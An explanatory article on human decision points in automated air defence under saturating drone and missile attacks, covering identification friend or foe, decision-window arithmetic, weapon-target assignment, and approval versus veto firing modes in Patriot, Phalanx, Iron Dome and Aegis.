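# Human stops in automated air defence under mass drone and missile attack

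## How an automated air defence system works

An automated air defence system uses sensors, computers and weapons to find aircraft, drones and missiles approaching a defended place, identify the dangerous ones and shoot at them. Computers do much of the work between the first radar echo and the shot, and in some settings all of it. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of 28 such systems, cites an estimate that 89 states operate air defences of this general kind. Because a computer can quickly fire at the wrong object, designers build in stops, which are points where firing halts or waits for a person.

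Suppose that such a system guards a hypothetical fuel depot on a coast. At two in the morning, forty attack drones come in from the sea over a few minutes, from several directions. The radar also picks up a forty-first object that nobody on duty can identify, flying about as fast as the drones and on course to pass over the depot. It may be another drone, a rescue helicopter, or a light aircraft whose pilot has not heard that the airspace is closed. The battery has enough ammunition at hand for all forty-one, and its computer could fire at all of them before a person had looked properly at any.

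### From detection to the check of the result

The US Navy teaches the following steps as the "detect-to-engage sequence", for instance in the training text *Detect to Engage Sequence for Fire Control*. Services divide the sequence into steps differently, but the work is much the same.

The first step is detection, in which a search radar sweeps the sky and registers an echo from the forty-first object. Radar gives range, direction and speed, but small drones do not always return a clear echo, so defenders add cameras, infrared sensors, microphones for motor noise and receivers that pick up control signals. *Small Drones, Big Problems* (Inside Unmanned Systems, 2026) describes a handbook in which the US military's counter-drone task force recommends layering these sensors because no single type is enough.

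A single radar echo gives only a dot, so the computer combines echoes from several sweeps into a track, a running record of one object's position, speed, course and presumed identity. Every later step uses the track, so a mistake in it can carry through to the shot. *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets* (US Office of Technology Assessment, 1993) describes two ordinary causes of such mistakes: a radar may stop showing two aircraft separately when they fly close together, or it may lose an aircraft behind a mountain and then pick it up again with no record of where it came from.

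The computer next tries to identify the track by comparing it with the zones in which the battery may fire, the known flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft, and any reply to an electronic query. The result is a label. *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (US Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2017) gives friendly, hostile, neutral and unknown as examples. A new edition of the doctrine appeared in April 2023, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations*, so the current wording may differ. The forty-first track is still labelled "unknown".

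The system has to rank the forty-one tracks on the screen. Bode and Watts describe this as a job for the command module, the computer at the centre of a battery, which applies criteria that people programmed beforehand. The ranking depends partly on how soon an object will arrive and what it is heading for. Commanders largely decide which places matter most long before the attack. Under the Joint Chiefs' doctrine, they list the places worth defending and score each one by how much the mission depends on it, how badly an attack would damage it and how likely an enemy is to attack it. They then allocate their weapons by priority, because there are usually more places on the list than weapons to cover them.

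The computer then pairs each target with a weapon that can reach it in time. People also shape this step in advance. On US Navy ships, the crew can enter rules by hand to select and adjust the combat system's automated reactions. The Navy specification *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)* requires manuals to cover this function.

Depending on the mode the crew has set, the system fires only if a person approves, fires unless a person objects, or fires without human involvement. In US doctrine, commit authority allows a unit to prepare to fire, for example by tracking and targeting the object, and engagement authority allows it to shoot. A unit with only commit authority must ask for engagement authority before it fires. The Joint Chiefs treat the decision to fire as separate even when a unit holds both authorities.

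On the Patriot, a US Army missile system, the operator can still abort a missile in flight, as Hawley (2017) notes in *Patriot Wars*. After the interceptor reaches the target, sensors check whether the track has ended. If it has not and there is time, the battery can try again. Each engagement runs from the decision to fire through this check.

Some of this automation dates from the Second World War, when US Navy gunners used a gunsight, the Mark 14, that corrected for how far an aircraft would travel before the shells arrived. The gunner still had to keep the aircraft in the sights by hand. As aircraft and missiles grew faster, designers automated more of the sequence, and computers now routinely detect, track and rank targets and pair weapons with them. People usually still supply context that the sensors lack, such as whether anyone expected a flight and what the rules of engagement allow,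 and in many systems they consent to the shot.

Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked on Patriot over some 35 years, says context is left to people because the system's algorithms were "brittle". They could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations, which are common in the lower sky where Patriot works. The counter-drone task force's 2026 handbook divides the work in roughly the same way. It assigns tracking objects and pointing sensors to automation, sorting data and flagging oddities to artificial intelligence, and choosing what to engage to people.

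Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis system can both automatically assign identities to the objects they track. The Joint Chiefs consider this useful in a crowded sky because it saves work and time, but they warn that it can lead to friendly fire (mistaken attacks on one's own or allied forces), shots at civilians, and enemy aircraft being identified as friendly.

### How the system tells friend from foe

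The main tool for identifying friendly aircraft is a radio exchange called identification friend or foe, or IFF. An interrogator, whose antenna points the same way as the radar, sends a coded query towards a detected object. A transponder, a radio set aboard the aircraft, sends back a coded reply, which appears on the radar screen. Airliners use a civilian version of the same equipment to report their flight number and altitude to air traffic control. The military version encrypts the query, so a transponder responds only to a valid one. NATO forces now use a standard called Mode 5. Its predecessor, Mode 4, is obsolete according to *AJP-3.3.5*, the alliance's doctrine on airspace control.

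A valid IFF reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because the exchange works only if both sides have the right equipment, in working order, with the right codes, and switched on. Many friendly small drones carry no transponder. Several experienced pilots told the Office of Technology Assessment that in Vietnam they had turned theirs off on entering enemy airspace, for fear that a reply would give them away. The fault can also be on the ground. Armada International's *Who Goes There* (2017) reports from the Royal Air Force inquiry that the Patriot battery that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 lacked the codes for one of the IFF modes and had no link to its battalion. US forces plan for such failures. The Air, Land, Sea Application Center's *MTTP for Combat Identification in a Joint Integrated Air Defense System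 (IFF)* (2002) is a manual on identifying aircraft when the encrypted exchange is not working normally.

How likely a silent aircraft is to be hostile depends on how many harmless and hostile aircraft are flying. Suppose there are 190 friendly or civilian aircraft and 10 hostile ones, and that one in ten of the harmless aircraft fails to reply while no hostile one ever does. Of the 29 silent aircraft, 19 are harmless, so a silent aircraft is hostile only about a third of the time. If the airspace is then closed, leaving 10 harmless aircraft, and 100 hostile ones attack, the same failure rate gives 101 silent aircraft, of which 100 are hostile. The Office of Technology Assessment similarly reasoned that in wars where the United States has overwhelming air superiority, an unidentified aircraft picked at random is likely to be friendly, so a missing reply probably does not justify firing.

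Crews therefore look for other evidence, much of it from how the object flies. Planners publish rules on altitude, heading, timing and route, and crews treat an aircraft that follows them as friendly. The best-known example is the corridor, one of a few lanes through a strip of airspace that a missile battery defends and friendly aircraft must otherwise avoid. Planners have to move these lanes often because an enemy can watch where friendly aircraft cross. Crews may treat an aircraft that breaks the rules as hostile if nothing else identifies it, even though it may be a friendly aircraft that is damaged or whose pilot is lost.

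Sensors can also look for physical signatures, such as the characteristic way a jet engine's spinning blades slightly alter the radar waves they reflect. This identifies the engine, not the aircraft, and the Office of Technology Assessment noted that the civilian Boeing 757 and the military C-17 transport use the same engine.

Sharing radar pictures lets units learn what an object did before they detected it. For example, a surveillance aircraft that saw an object take off from an enemy airfield can report this to a battery that detected it only in its last minutes. The 1993 report set the goal of a composite picture, in which every unit contributes what it has seen and no single measurement determines what an object is. This works as long as the links between units work and nobody loses the track.

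Drones make most of these methods less useful. The two sides often fly similar or identical models, and NATO's planners concede that it may be difficult to tell friendly, hostile and neutral drones apart, especially small ones. One of their remedies is to keep their own small drones to set heights and routes. The problem can last for weeks in peacetime. In December 2023, unidentified drones flew over Joint Base Langley-Eustis in Virginia on and off for 17 days, and the Air Force moved its F-22 fighters away before officials could establish whose drones they were.

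The crew at the depot has no reply from the forty-first object, no matching flight plan and no record of where it took off. It could be an attack drone or a light aircraft with a failed radio.

### The main families

Close-in guns are the last line of defence for a ship or a base. The best known is the American Phalanx, a radar-guided rapid-fire gun. Its makers had built more than 850 for over twenty countries by 2017.

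Area missile systems such as Patriot on land and Aegis at sea protect a much wider space against aircraft, cruise missiles and, in later versions, some ballistic missiles. Friendly and civilian aircraft also fly in that space, so identification is the biggest problem for them.

Rocket defences such as Israel's Iron Dome intercept short-range rockets and shells. Iron Dome's computer predicts where each rocket will land, and the system normally does not fire at those heading for open ground.

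Interceptor drones, the newest family, are small unmanned aircraft that ram an attacking drone or explode beside it. They usually cost far less than a missile. Some can break off late in the approach, which a fired shell cannot do.

### Stops, and the two ways of being wrong

A stop is a point built into an automated system where it halts an engagement or waits for a person before continuing. The condition that activates a stop is its trigger. At the depot, the designers might have allowed the computer to fire at any track labelled "hostile" but required it to wait for the operator if the label was "unknown". The computer would then fire at the forty drones immediately but wait for the operator to look at the forty-first object. Crews sometimes improvise stops. After the loss of the Tornado in 2003, according to Hawley, US commanders had Patriot units put their launchers on standby, so that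 the system could keep processing targets but could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready.

A human stop may prevent a mistaken shot that could kill friendly forces or civilians, but it may also allow a leaker, an attacking drone or missile that gets past the defence.

The 1991 Gulf War showed the consequences of both. *Who Goes There*, another chapter of the Office of Technology Assessment's report, attributes 35 of the 148 American combat deaths to friendly fire of all kinds. Friendly aircraft often strayed into the Army's air defence areas, but Patriot batteries shot none of them down because they were under a standing order not to fire at aircraft. The same order meant that they contributed almost nothing to the defence against aircraft. The coalition could accept this because it controlled the sky, but the depot could not.

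A rough calculation shows how the two errors compare. Suppose a leaker would kill 10 people at the depot and shooting down a passenger aircraft would kill 90. If the chance that the object is hostile is *p*, holding fire would lose 10 × *p* lives on average and firing would lose 90 × (1 − *p*). The two are equal at *p* = 0.9, so on these numbers the crew should fire only if it is more than 90 per cent sure. A silent aircraft in the busy sky described earlier has only a one in three chance of being hostile, so the crew should hold fire. In the closed sky, the chance is above 90 per cent and the crew should fire. The calculation leaves out the law and the chance that the shot misses, but it shows that the certainty needed to fire depends on how many lives each error would lose.

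Official doctrine moves the threshold in the same way. The Joint Chiefs accept that under many simultaneous attacks, possibly with weapons of mass destruction, a commander may have to rely on less certain identification and run a greater risk of friendly fire to stop an attacker from getting through. NATO's planners let commanders take more risk with their own drones than with crewed aircraft, but their sample risk table for sharing airspace allows no risk to civil aviation. The National Academies' *Avoiding Surprise in an Era of Global Technology Advances* (2005) makes the general point that precautions against friendly fire are worth adding up to some level, beyond which stricter ones do harm of their own.

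A stop can ease this trade-off if the wait produces better information. Reaching the pilot of the forty-first track by radio during a ten-second stop may save a planeload of people. If nobody learns anything in that time, the object only gets closer while the operator has forty other tracks to watch.

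## Saturation and the time left to decide

An attack saturates an air defence when targets arrive faster than the defence can deal with them, so the number of drones per minute matters more than the total. If a battery can handle six drones a minute, sixty arriving in five minutes would saturate it, at twelve a minute, but six hundred spread evenly over a ten-hour night would not, because only one would arrive each minute.

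A battery can also run out of interceptors. If the same battery began the ten-hour night with 200 interceptors and fired one at each drone, it would be empty after three hours and twenty minutes, even though its crew never had to hurry. More interceptors would solve that problem but would not give a crew facing twelve drones a minute more time to decide. Decoys make both problems worse, since an unarmed drone can take as much of the crew's time and draw as many shots as an armed one.

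People also use "swarm" loosely for any large group of drones, but in the strict sense the drones must coordinate in flight. Sixty drones on preset routes can saturate a battery without exchanging a signal, and six may be too few even if they coordinate closely. Researchers do not always use the strict sense either. *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense* (Palmas, 2025) simulates attackers whose routes are set before the attack. *Critical Infrastructure Defense Against Aerial Swarms Under Sensing Uncertainty* (Pandey and Muniraj, 2026) models attackers that can communicate when they are close together.

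### How large recent attacks have been

On the night of 22 to 23 February 2025, Russia launched 267 drones at Ukraine, its largest drone attack yet, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *One killed as largest ever barrage of Russian drones attacks Ukraine* (2025). By July 2025 the record was 728 drones and 13 missiles in one night, according to Shepparton News' *Russia attacks Ukraine with record number of drones*. Interfax-Ukraine's *Russia launches record 948 drones at Ukraine in 24 hours* (2026) gives the Ukrainian Air Force's count for 23 and 24 March 2026. The largest attack as of November 2026 came on 13 and 14 May, when Russia launched 1,567 drones and 56 missiles, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Record number of Ukrainian drones launched at Russia* (2026).

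Ukraine now launches attacks of similar size. Russia's Defence Ministry claimed to have intercepted 1,336 Ukrainian drones overnight into 16 November 2026, and the mayor of Moscow said about 600 had headed for the region around the capital. The Kyiv Independent could not verify either figure.

These totals cover different lengths of time, so they give only a rough idea of growth. They are also a poor measure of saturation, which depends on when and where the drones arrive. The March 2026 attack is more useful because the Air Force gave hours for part of it. It reported 556 drones between 09:00 and 18:00, or roughly one a minute. That was the rate for the whole country, and no single battery faced all of it. Ukraine's Defence Ministry said about 250 of the day's drones were used in the Kyiv region, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Almost 1,000 Shahed drones and 94% of targets shot down* (2026).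 Spread evenly over 24 hours, that would be about one every six minutes.

However, attackers do not spread their drones evenly. Many of the drones on 24 March entered from the north, according to the Air Force statement in Ukrinform's *Nearly 1,000 drones in one day* (2026). The May attack came in two main waves, which Kyiv Post's *Russia Hits Ukraine With Record 1,400+ Drones Amid Renewed Peace Push* put at about 750 and 650 drones. If 50 of Kyiv's 250 drones had reached one district within five minutes, its defenders would have faced ten a minute, although the regional average that day was one every six minutes. The published figures are too coarse to show how often drones arrive this close together.

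The Ukrainian Air Force said that it neutralised 541 of the 556 daytime drones, or 97 per cent, and recorded 15 impacts. "Neutralised" includes drones that the defenders jammed as well as those they shot down, and the count comes from one side in the war. The Defence Ministry also gave a different total for the day, 999 drones compared with the Air Force's 948. Even if the 97 per cent is right, about 42 of the 1,567 drones in the May attack would have got through at the same rate.

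### The decision window

The decision window is the time between detecting a target and the last moment at which firing can still stop it. A simple formula gives its length:

decision window = (detection distance − kill distance) ÷ speed − interceptor flight time

The kill distance is how far from the defended place the target must be when the interceptor destroys it. It is greater than zero because wreckage keeps moving forward as it falls and a warhead may explode in the air.

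Suppose that the fuel depot's radar detects drones at 15 km, that the battery must destroy them before they come within 2 km, and that they fly at 50 metres per second (180 km/h). They need 260 seconds to cover the 13 km in between. If an interceptor takes 60 seconds to reach its target, the last useful moment to fire comes 200 seconds after detection. (A real interceptor takes longer to reach a distant target than a near one, but a fixed time keeps the arithmetic simple.)

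Only part of those 200 seconds is available for judgement. If the computer needs 20 seconds of radar sweeps to build a reliable track and label it, 180 remain. If the commander also wants time for a second shot in case the first misses, he or she must fire the first at least 60 seconds earlier, which leaves at most 120.

Higher drone speed shortens the window disproportionately. At 150 metres per second, the drones cover the same 13 km in about 87 seconds. The interceptor still needs 60 seconds, which leaves a window of about 27 seconds. Tripling the speed has therefore cut the window by almost nine-tenths. At about 217 metres per second the window disappears, because an interceptor fired at the instant of detection would only just arrive in time.

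Detecting drones farther away helps most when they are slow. An extra kilometre of detection distance adds 20 seconds to the time left to decide when drones fly at 50 metres per second, but fewer than 7 seconds at 150. A faster interceptor adds the same number of seconds whatever the drones' speed, so it extends that time by a larger proportion when they are fast.

### The operator as the bottleneck

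Suppose 60 drones reach the 15 km line together, at 50 metres per second. The system is in approval mode, meaning that it fires only after a person says yes, and the one operator on duty needs 10 seconds to check each track. In 200 seconds the operator can approve 20 shots, so the system does not fire at the other 40 drones.

The battery can fire more shots than the operator can approve. A launch channel is the equipment that one shot occupies from launch to result, such as a launcher and the link that guides the interceptor. The battery has ten channels, and each shot occupies one for 60 seconds. Each channel can therefore fire at 0, 60, 120 and 180 seconds, which makes 40 shots in all. With one approval every 10 seconds, only about six of the ten channels are in use at a time.

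Full automation would double the number of shots but still leave 20 of the 60 drones unengaged. A second operator working through different tracks would match full automation in this case. So would a single operator who needed only 5 seconds per track, though a check that short may not be worth having.

The balance changes with the speed of the drones:

| Drone speed | Decision window | Shots one operator can approve | Shots ten channels can make | Drones unengaged with the operator | Drones unengaged with full automation |
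|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m/s | 200 s | 20 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| 100 m/s | 70 s | 7 | 20 | 53 | 40 |
| 150 m/s | about 27 s | 2 | 10 | 58 | 50 |

Automation lets the battery engage only eight more drones at 150 metres per second, compared with 20 more at 50, because each channel has time for just one shot at the higher speed. The gain is smaller even though automation multiplies the number of shots by five at 150 metres per second, compared with two at 50. Against fast drones, the battery needs more channels and earlier detection as well as quicker decisions.

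Some shots also miss. If four in five hit, the 20 shots that the operator approves at 50 metres per second destroy 16 drones and the 40 automatic shots destroy 32. That leaves 44 leakers with the operator and 28 without.

The example is harsh because all 60 drones arrive at once. If they arrive in a stream, the crew has a new window for each drone, and the outcome depends on the arrival rate. One operator can approve six shots a minute, and ten channels can together fire ten. Below six drones a minute, the crew can check every track and still engage every drone. Above ten, some drones get through whether a person or the system makes the decision. Individual approval determines whether some drones get through only when the rate is between six and ten.

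Even there, a crew can absorb a short surge at a rate that would overwhelm it over an hour, because a track can wait up to 200 seconds for its turn. If eight drones arrive each minute, the operator falls two further behind each minute. After about ten minutes, the queue reaches 20 tracks, the wait fills the 200-second window, and the first drone goes unengaged.

If the depot's forty drones and the unidentified object all arrive together, an operator who has to approve every shot can deal with only half the drones. If the computer is allowed to fire by itself at tracks labelled "hostile", the ten channels have just enough time for all forty drones, and the operator can spend the full 200 seconds on the unidentified object. A stop on that one track barely weakens the defence, provided that it does not reserve a launch channel while the operator thinks. Every 60 seconds that a channel spends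 waiting can mean one fewer shot at a drone.

### How software assigns weapons to targets

When there are more drones than shots, the system has to decide which drones to leave, and engineers call this the weapon-target assignment problem. In its standard form, each target has a value, meaning the damage it would do if it got through, and each weapon has some chance of destroying each target. The software looks for the assignment that makes the expected remaining damage as small as possible:

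expected damage = the sum, over all targets, of value × the chance that every weapon assigned to the target misses

Suppose one drone would do 10 units of damage and another 3, and that every shot has an 80 per cent chance of hitting. A first shot at the more dangerous drone cuts its expected damage from 10 units to 2. A second shot at it would prevent a further 1.6 units, while a shot at the lesser drone would prevent 2.4, so the second shot should go to the lesser drone.

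Greedy assignment is a simple method that picks the best available pairing of weapon and target, then the best of those left, and so on. It can go wrong when weapons differ. Suppose launcher A has a 90 per cent chance of destroying the first drone and an 80 per cent chance of destroying the second, while launcher B has an 80 per cent chance against the first and only 10 per cent against the second. The greedy method assigns A to the first drone, because that is the best single pairing, and leaves B with a 10 per cent chance against the second. On average, the two shots destroy one drone. If A fires at the second drone and B at the first, they destroy an average of 1.6.

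Pandey and Muniraj use an exact method, the Hungarian method, which compares whole assignments instead of single pairings. It finds the best one-to-one assignment of weapons to targets without trying every combination. By their formula for its workload, ten weapons and 60 targets would need on the order of 6,000 elementary steps. An ordinary computer can do that in a small fraction of a second, so computing time does not limit the defence.

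The software also has to repeat the calculation as the attack changes. A drone that turns towards the fuel tanks moves up the list. When an interceptor destroys a drone, that drone drops off the list and the weapon assigned to it becomes free. A drone that survives a shot goes back on the list, with less time left to stop it.

A gun needs time to turn to a new target, though, and an interceptor drone that changes course has wasted part of its flight. Pandey and Muniraj point out that frequent switching loses chances to intercept, while too little switching delays the response to a drone that is about to get through, so their method limits how often a defender may change targets. Human approval has a similar difficulty, because if the order of priority changes during a 10-second check, the operator may approve a shot at a drone that is no longer the most urgent.

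### How much better software helps

Palmas tested whether a computer could learn to choose targets better than a hand-written rule. He used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions in a simulator and gradually favours those that score higher. In each simulated attack, four fixed weapons defended an area with three protected zones of different value against 50 drones. At every step the program chose a target for each weapon. It lost points whenever a drone hit a zone, in proportion to the drone's explosive power and the zone's value.

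The simulator included some real-world difficulties. The weapons took time to turn and recharge, and the program received noisy position data and sometimes wrong information about a drone's size and explosive power. For example, it identified a medium-power warhead correctly only 40 per cent of the time.

Palmas then ran 500 simulated attacks to compare the trained program with a hand-written rule that ranked drones by their distance from the zones, adjusted for the zones' size and value and the drones' explosive power. With the rule, the attacks did 52.1 per cent of the damage they would have done if every drone had hit its target, and with the program they did 40.7 per cent, about a fifth less. The program also kept the weapons locked on to targets 66.8 per cent of the time, compared with 53.3 per cent for the rule.

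That is a real gain within the simulator, but the comparison was not demanding. The formula for the hand-written rule leaves out the drones' speed and where each weapon is already pointing. A slow drone 60 metres from a zone can therefore outrank a fast one 90 metres away that will arrive sooner. The learned policy's inputs included the weapons' aim, and speed could be calculated from the drones' successive positions, so a better rule might close part of the gap. Palmas did not test the program against an exact assignment method.

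The 40.7 per cent also shows that ranking the targets better can do little against an attack that is too large. Four weapons could not stop 50 drones in the time available, whichever they engaged first.

Pandey and Muniraj's study uses defending drones in place of fixed weapons. Ten attackers try to enter a cylindrical zone, and six faster defenders try to catch them. The software estimates how soon each attacker will arrive, how great a risk it poses and how important it seems within the swarm, then assigns defenders and reassigns them as new detections come in. The defenders caught 99.9 per cent of the attackers over 5,000 runs with perfect sensing, and 85.6 per cent over another 5,000 with imperfect sensing.

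With ten attackers, an interception rate of 85.6 per cent means that an average of 1.4 get through per attack. If each interception were independent of the others, the defence would stop all ten only about 21 per cent of the time. Further tests in the same paper came close to that figure: the full method stopped every attacker in 23 of 100 runs under normal conditions. A few leakers from a large raid may be tolerable for a city, but one may be enough to start a fire that destroys a fuel depot.

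In those further tests, Pandey and Muniraj removed or replaced parts of their method to see which ones mattered. Greedy assignment cut the share of runs without a leaker from 23 per cent to 7, a larger difference than chance would easily explain. Most of the other changes made no clear difference. A version that ranked attackers only by arrival time kept the zone clear in 26 per cent of runs, and a version that could not switch defenders between targets did so in 22 per cent. With 100 runs each, those figures are too close to tell apart. The results favour a simple ranking by time combined with an exact assignment, at least in this simulator. They compared their method only with variants of itself, so they do not show how it compares with other methods.

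They also prove a limit on how long the defence should take on average, and the proof treats saturation as a separate case. Time runs in rounds. While attackers outnumber defenders, the number that the defence can expect to remove per round depends on the number of defenders, and extra attackers do not raise it. Once defenders outnumber attackers, the defence removes a roughly constant fraction of the survivors each round. With immediate detection, the limit is:

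average rounds to finish ≤ (*A* − *D*) ÷ (*e* × *D*) + (1 + ln *D*) ÷ *e*

Here *A* is the number of attackers, *D* is the number of defenders, which is smaller than *A*, and ln is the natural logarithm. The effectiveness of a round, *e*, combines the share of possible interceptions that the defenders attempt with the chance that each succeeds. With 60 attackers, 10 defenders and an effectiveness of 0.5, the limit is 10 rounds for the saturated phase and about 7 for the rest. Doubling the attackers to 120 raises the limit for the saturated phase to 22 rounds and leaves the limit for the rest unchanged.

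The proof guarantees that the defence will eventually finish, but it assumes that the defence can keep working until no attackers remain. A real defence has only the decision window, so it may run out of time first. If each round took 20 seconds, ten rounds would use up the whole 200 seconds in the depot example before the defenders had caught up with the attack.

### What the simulations leave out

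In both simulations, the software can choose only attackers as targets. There are no airliners or rescue helicopters, and the software never has to tell Pandey and Muniraj's defending drones from the attackers. It therefore cannot shoot at the wrong thing, however quickly it fires, and a program that never paused before firing would score best. The studies can measure how many attackers get through, but not the mistaken shots that a human stop is supposed to prevent.

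Neither study tests its program with a human operator. Palmas presents the program as decision support, with an operator approving or changing its recommendations, but the simulated space is only 200 metres across. The fastest drones fly at 30 metres per second and can reach the nearest zone in little more than three seconds. An operator who needed 10 seconds per track could not approve a shot at such a drone in time. The test measures the program acting alone, so its results may not hold when a person must review each recommendation first.

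The simulated attackers are also simpler than real ones. Palmas's drones do not change their plans in response to the defence, and the study lists decoys, stealthy drones and coordinated groups as future work. Pandey and Muniraj's attackers either take the fastest route or follow one of four fixed movement patterns, such as weaving or approaching from the side. An enemy who learned how the software ranked targets could send cheap drones that would rank high and draw fire away from the dangerous ones.

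Pandey and Muniraj simulate missed detections, which Palmas leaves for later work. When they made the software ignore all but its more confident detections, the share of runs in which no attacker got through stayed about the same for the full method, at 27 per cent. Moving from perfect to imperfect sensing made much more difference than any of the changes to the decision software. It reduced interceptions from 99.9 to 85.6 per cent, which, with the same independence assumption as before, lowers the chance of stopping all ten attackers from about 99 per cent to 21 per cent.

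### When nothing detects the drone

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, an Iranian drone hit a US Army command post at Port Shuaiba, a commercial port in Kuwait, killing six soldiers and wounding 35. In December 2026, the Associated Press reported on an Army review of nearly 400 pages, much of it redacted, after obtaining a copy. The Army had not released it publicly, according to ABC News' *US soldiers' accounts contradict Army's finding that it made 'every effort'* (2026).

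The review found that neither radar nor any other defensive measure detected the drone and that no alarm sounded before it struck. The soldiers had been sheltering in bunkers since seven that morning. At about 9:38 a loudspeaker announced the all-clear, and they took off their helmets and went back to work. The drone came through the roof just before ten, according to The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026).

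According to the review, the defence had no track of the drone, so saturation does not explain this loss. There was no target for a computer to rank or for a person to approve or stop firing at. The detection distance in the formula was zero, which left no time to decide. Neither faster software nor a different rule about who decides to fire would have made a difference.

It is less clear why nothing detected the drone. Arab News' *Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait evaded US defenses* cites an anonymous US official who said investigators had identified it as a jet-powered Shahed and concluded that it evaded the defences. The Army said all US bases in Kuwait had layered defences against missiles and drones, but soldiers at the port gave a different account in sworn statements. One knew of no air defence there, and several described trying to get a counter-drone system in the days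 before the attack. One of them said the Army had called the system "not a priority" for the site.

The remedy depends on which account is correct. If working sensors covered the port and missed the drone, the Army needs better sensors, or more kinds of them. If no suitable sensors covered the port, the failure was in deciding which places to protect.

In cases like the depot's, late detection is more common than no detection, and it makes the choice of weapon important. Suppose the depot's radar picks up a drone at 3 km instead of 15 km. At 50 metres per second, the drone reaches the 2 km line in 20 seconds, so an interceptor that needs 60 seconds cannot get there in time. A close-in gun that must destroy the drone by 500 metres, with shells that take 2 seconds to arrive, still leaves 48 seconds to decide, in which one operator could check four tracks.

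## Who starts the shot: approval, veto and unsupervised firing

If five drones arrive together and a gun's operator has time to check only four, the mode that the crew has set determines whether the gun fires at the fifth. In approval mode it holds fire because nobody approved the shot, whereas in veto mode it fires because nobody objected.

The modes differ in what happens if the operator does nothing. In approval mode, which engineers also call management by consent, the system prepares the shot but does not fire unless the operator approves. In veto mode, or management by exception, it fires unless a person says no in time. In unsupervised mode it also fires, but nobody can intervene in the individual shot, although people chose where and when to switch the system on.

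This default matters most under saturation, because an overloaded operator does nothing about most tracks. In the earlier example, 60 slow drones reached the depot together. In approval mode, the operator could approve only 20 shots, so the battery did not engage the other 40 drones, which became leakers. In veto mode, the battery could fire 40 shots, but the operator could still check only 20 tracks, so at least 20 shots would go ahead unchecked.

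A crew can also mix modes, as at the depot, where only tracks labelled "unknown" would wait for approval.

### Why "in the loop" is a poor guide

Debates about autonomous weapons usually sort them by whether a person is "in the loop", "on the loop" or "out of the loop". The loop is a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, which the US Air Force officer John Boyd developed. The phrases sound exact, but writers draw the lines between them in different places. Bode and Watts use five levels, which they base on the work of the roboticist Noel Sharkey. The last two columns apply the test of the idle operator to each level:

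| What the person does | Bode and Watts's phrase | If the person does nothing | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberates about a specific target, then starts the attack | in the loop | no shot | approval |
| Chooses from a list of targets that a program suggests | in the loop | no shot | approval |
| Approves a target that a program selected | on the loop | no shot | approval |
| Has a limited time to veto a target that a program selected | on the loop | shot | veto |
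| Takes no part | out of the loop | shot | unsupervised |

"On the loop" covers both the third level, where the system fires only if the operator approves, and the fourth, where it fires unless the operator vetoes the shot. Many other writers would call the third level "in the loop".

Bode and Watts draw their line because at the third level the program picks the target and the person only reacts, which takes less independent judgement than choosing a target. That difference is real, but someone who hears that an operator is "on the loop" still cannot tell whether the weapon fires when the operator is busy.

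If the operator freezes or the screen goes dark, the system holds fire in approval mode and shoots in veto mode. If the operator says yes to everything, both modes produce the same shots. In that case, it is fair to argue, as some do, that approval can in practice become a timed veto when the system runs at machine speed.

### Patriot, Phalanx and Iron Dome

Patriot has two firing settings. Bertuccelli (2004) describes them in *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study*, a class presentation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that draws partly on a US Army field manual. The semi-automatic setting is an approval mode, in which the computer prompts the crew and the crew responds. One officer identifies the target and decides whether to engage it, and an assistant helps with the tracks and fires the missile. In the automatic setting, the system engages without input from the crew.

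A switch set to "automatic" could mean either veto mode or unsupervised firing, depending on whether the crew can intervene. The console that Bertuccelli describes has an override in front of the operator, so the automatic setting works as veto mode when the crew is attentive and has enough time. If the crew is away from the console or has no time to react, the same setting is unsupervised.

Bertuccelli asked why crews chose automatic mode despite doubts about the radar. He pointed to fear, time pressure and unequal stakes, since a missed missile could kill thousands, while a mistaken shot at a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten. By the calculation used earlier for the depot, weighing 1,000 lives against 10 would justify firing at an object with only a 1 per cent chance of being hostile. A crew that expects a chemical warhead on a city could justify almost any shot this way, so the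 result depends heavily on whether that expectation is sound.

The Phalanx gun can search, track, fire and check the result by itself once its crew switches it to automatic. Guns of this kind have little time to respond. Suppose a missile flies at 300 metres per second, the radar detects it at 3 km, the gun must destroy it before it comes within 500 metres, and the shells take 2 seconds to arrive. That leaves about six seconds to decide whether to fire. An operator who needs ten seconds would be too slow, so the crew instead decides when to turn the automatic setting on.

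The public record is less clear about whether a person must approve each Iron Dome launch. The computer picks out the rockets worth shooting at, but accounts of the system often add only that a person can override it. Bode and Watts report that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, gave the override as one reason for treating Iron Dome and the Phalanx as less worrying. An override can exist in both approval and veto mode, so it does not show whether Iron Dome fires when a crew facing a large salvo does nothing.

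The Campaign's other reason was that both systems work within tight limits and shoot at munitions, not people. That fairly describes a gun firing at a missile, but Bode and Watts note that the Phalanx can also engage small surface craft, which often have people aboard.

### How Aegis crews write firing rules

Crews of ships with the Aegis system can make part of the decision before any target exists. They do so with the hand-entered rules mentioned earlier, which they call doctrine and which work as if-then statements. The Navy does not publish the rules that its ships use, and it is not publicly known how often a crew has let one fire without a further order. An invented rule shows the principle:

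If a track comes from the open sea, flies faster than 200 metres per second and below 100 metres, sends no friendly reply and is within 20 km, then fire.

The crew writes this rule during a quiet period, based on the likely enemy missiles and the local air routes, and checks whether any friendly or civilian flight would match it. The rule has no effect until the danger grows and someone with the authority activates it. The computer then compares every track with the rule's conditions each time the radar updates that track. The rule stays in force until a person deactivates it or a time limit runs out.

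A rule can also trigger a milder response than firing, such as sounding an alarm, or assigning a missile and waiting for approval. One set of rules can therefore put fast, low tracks from the sea in veto mode and leave everything else in approval mode.

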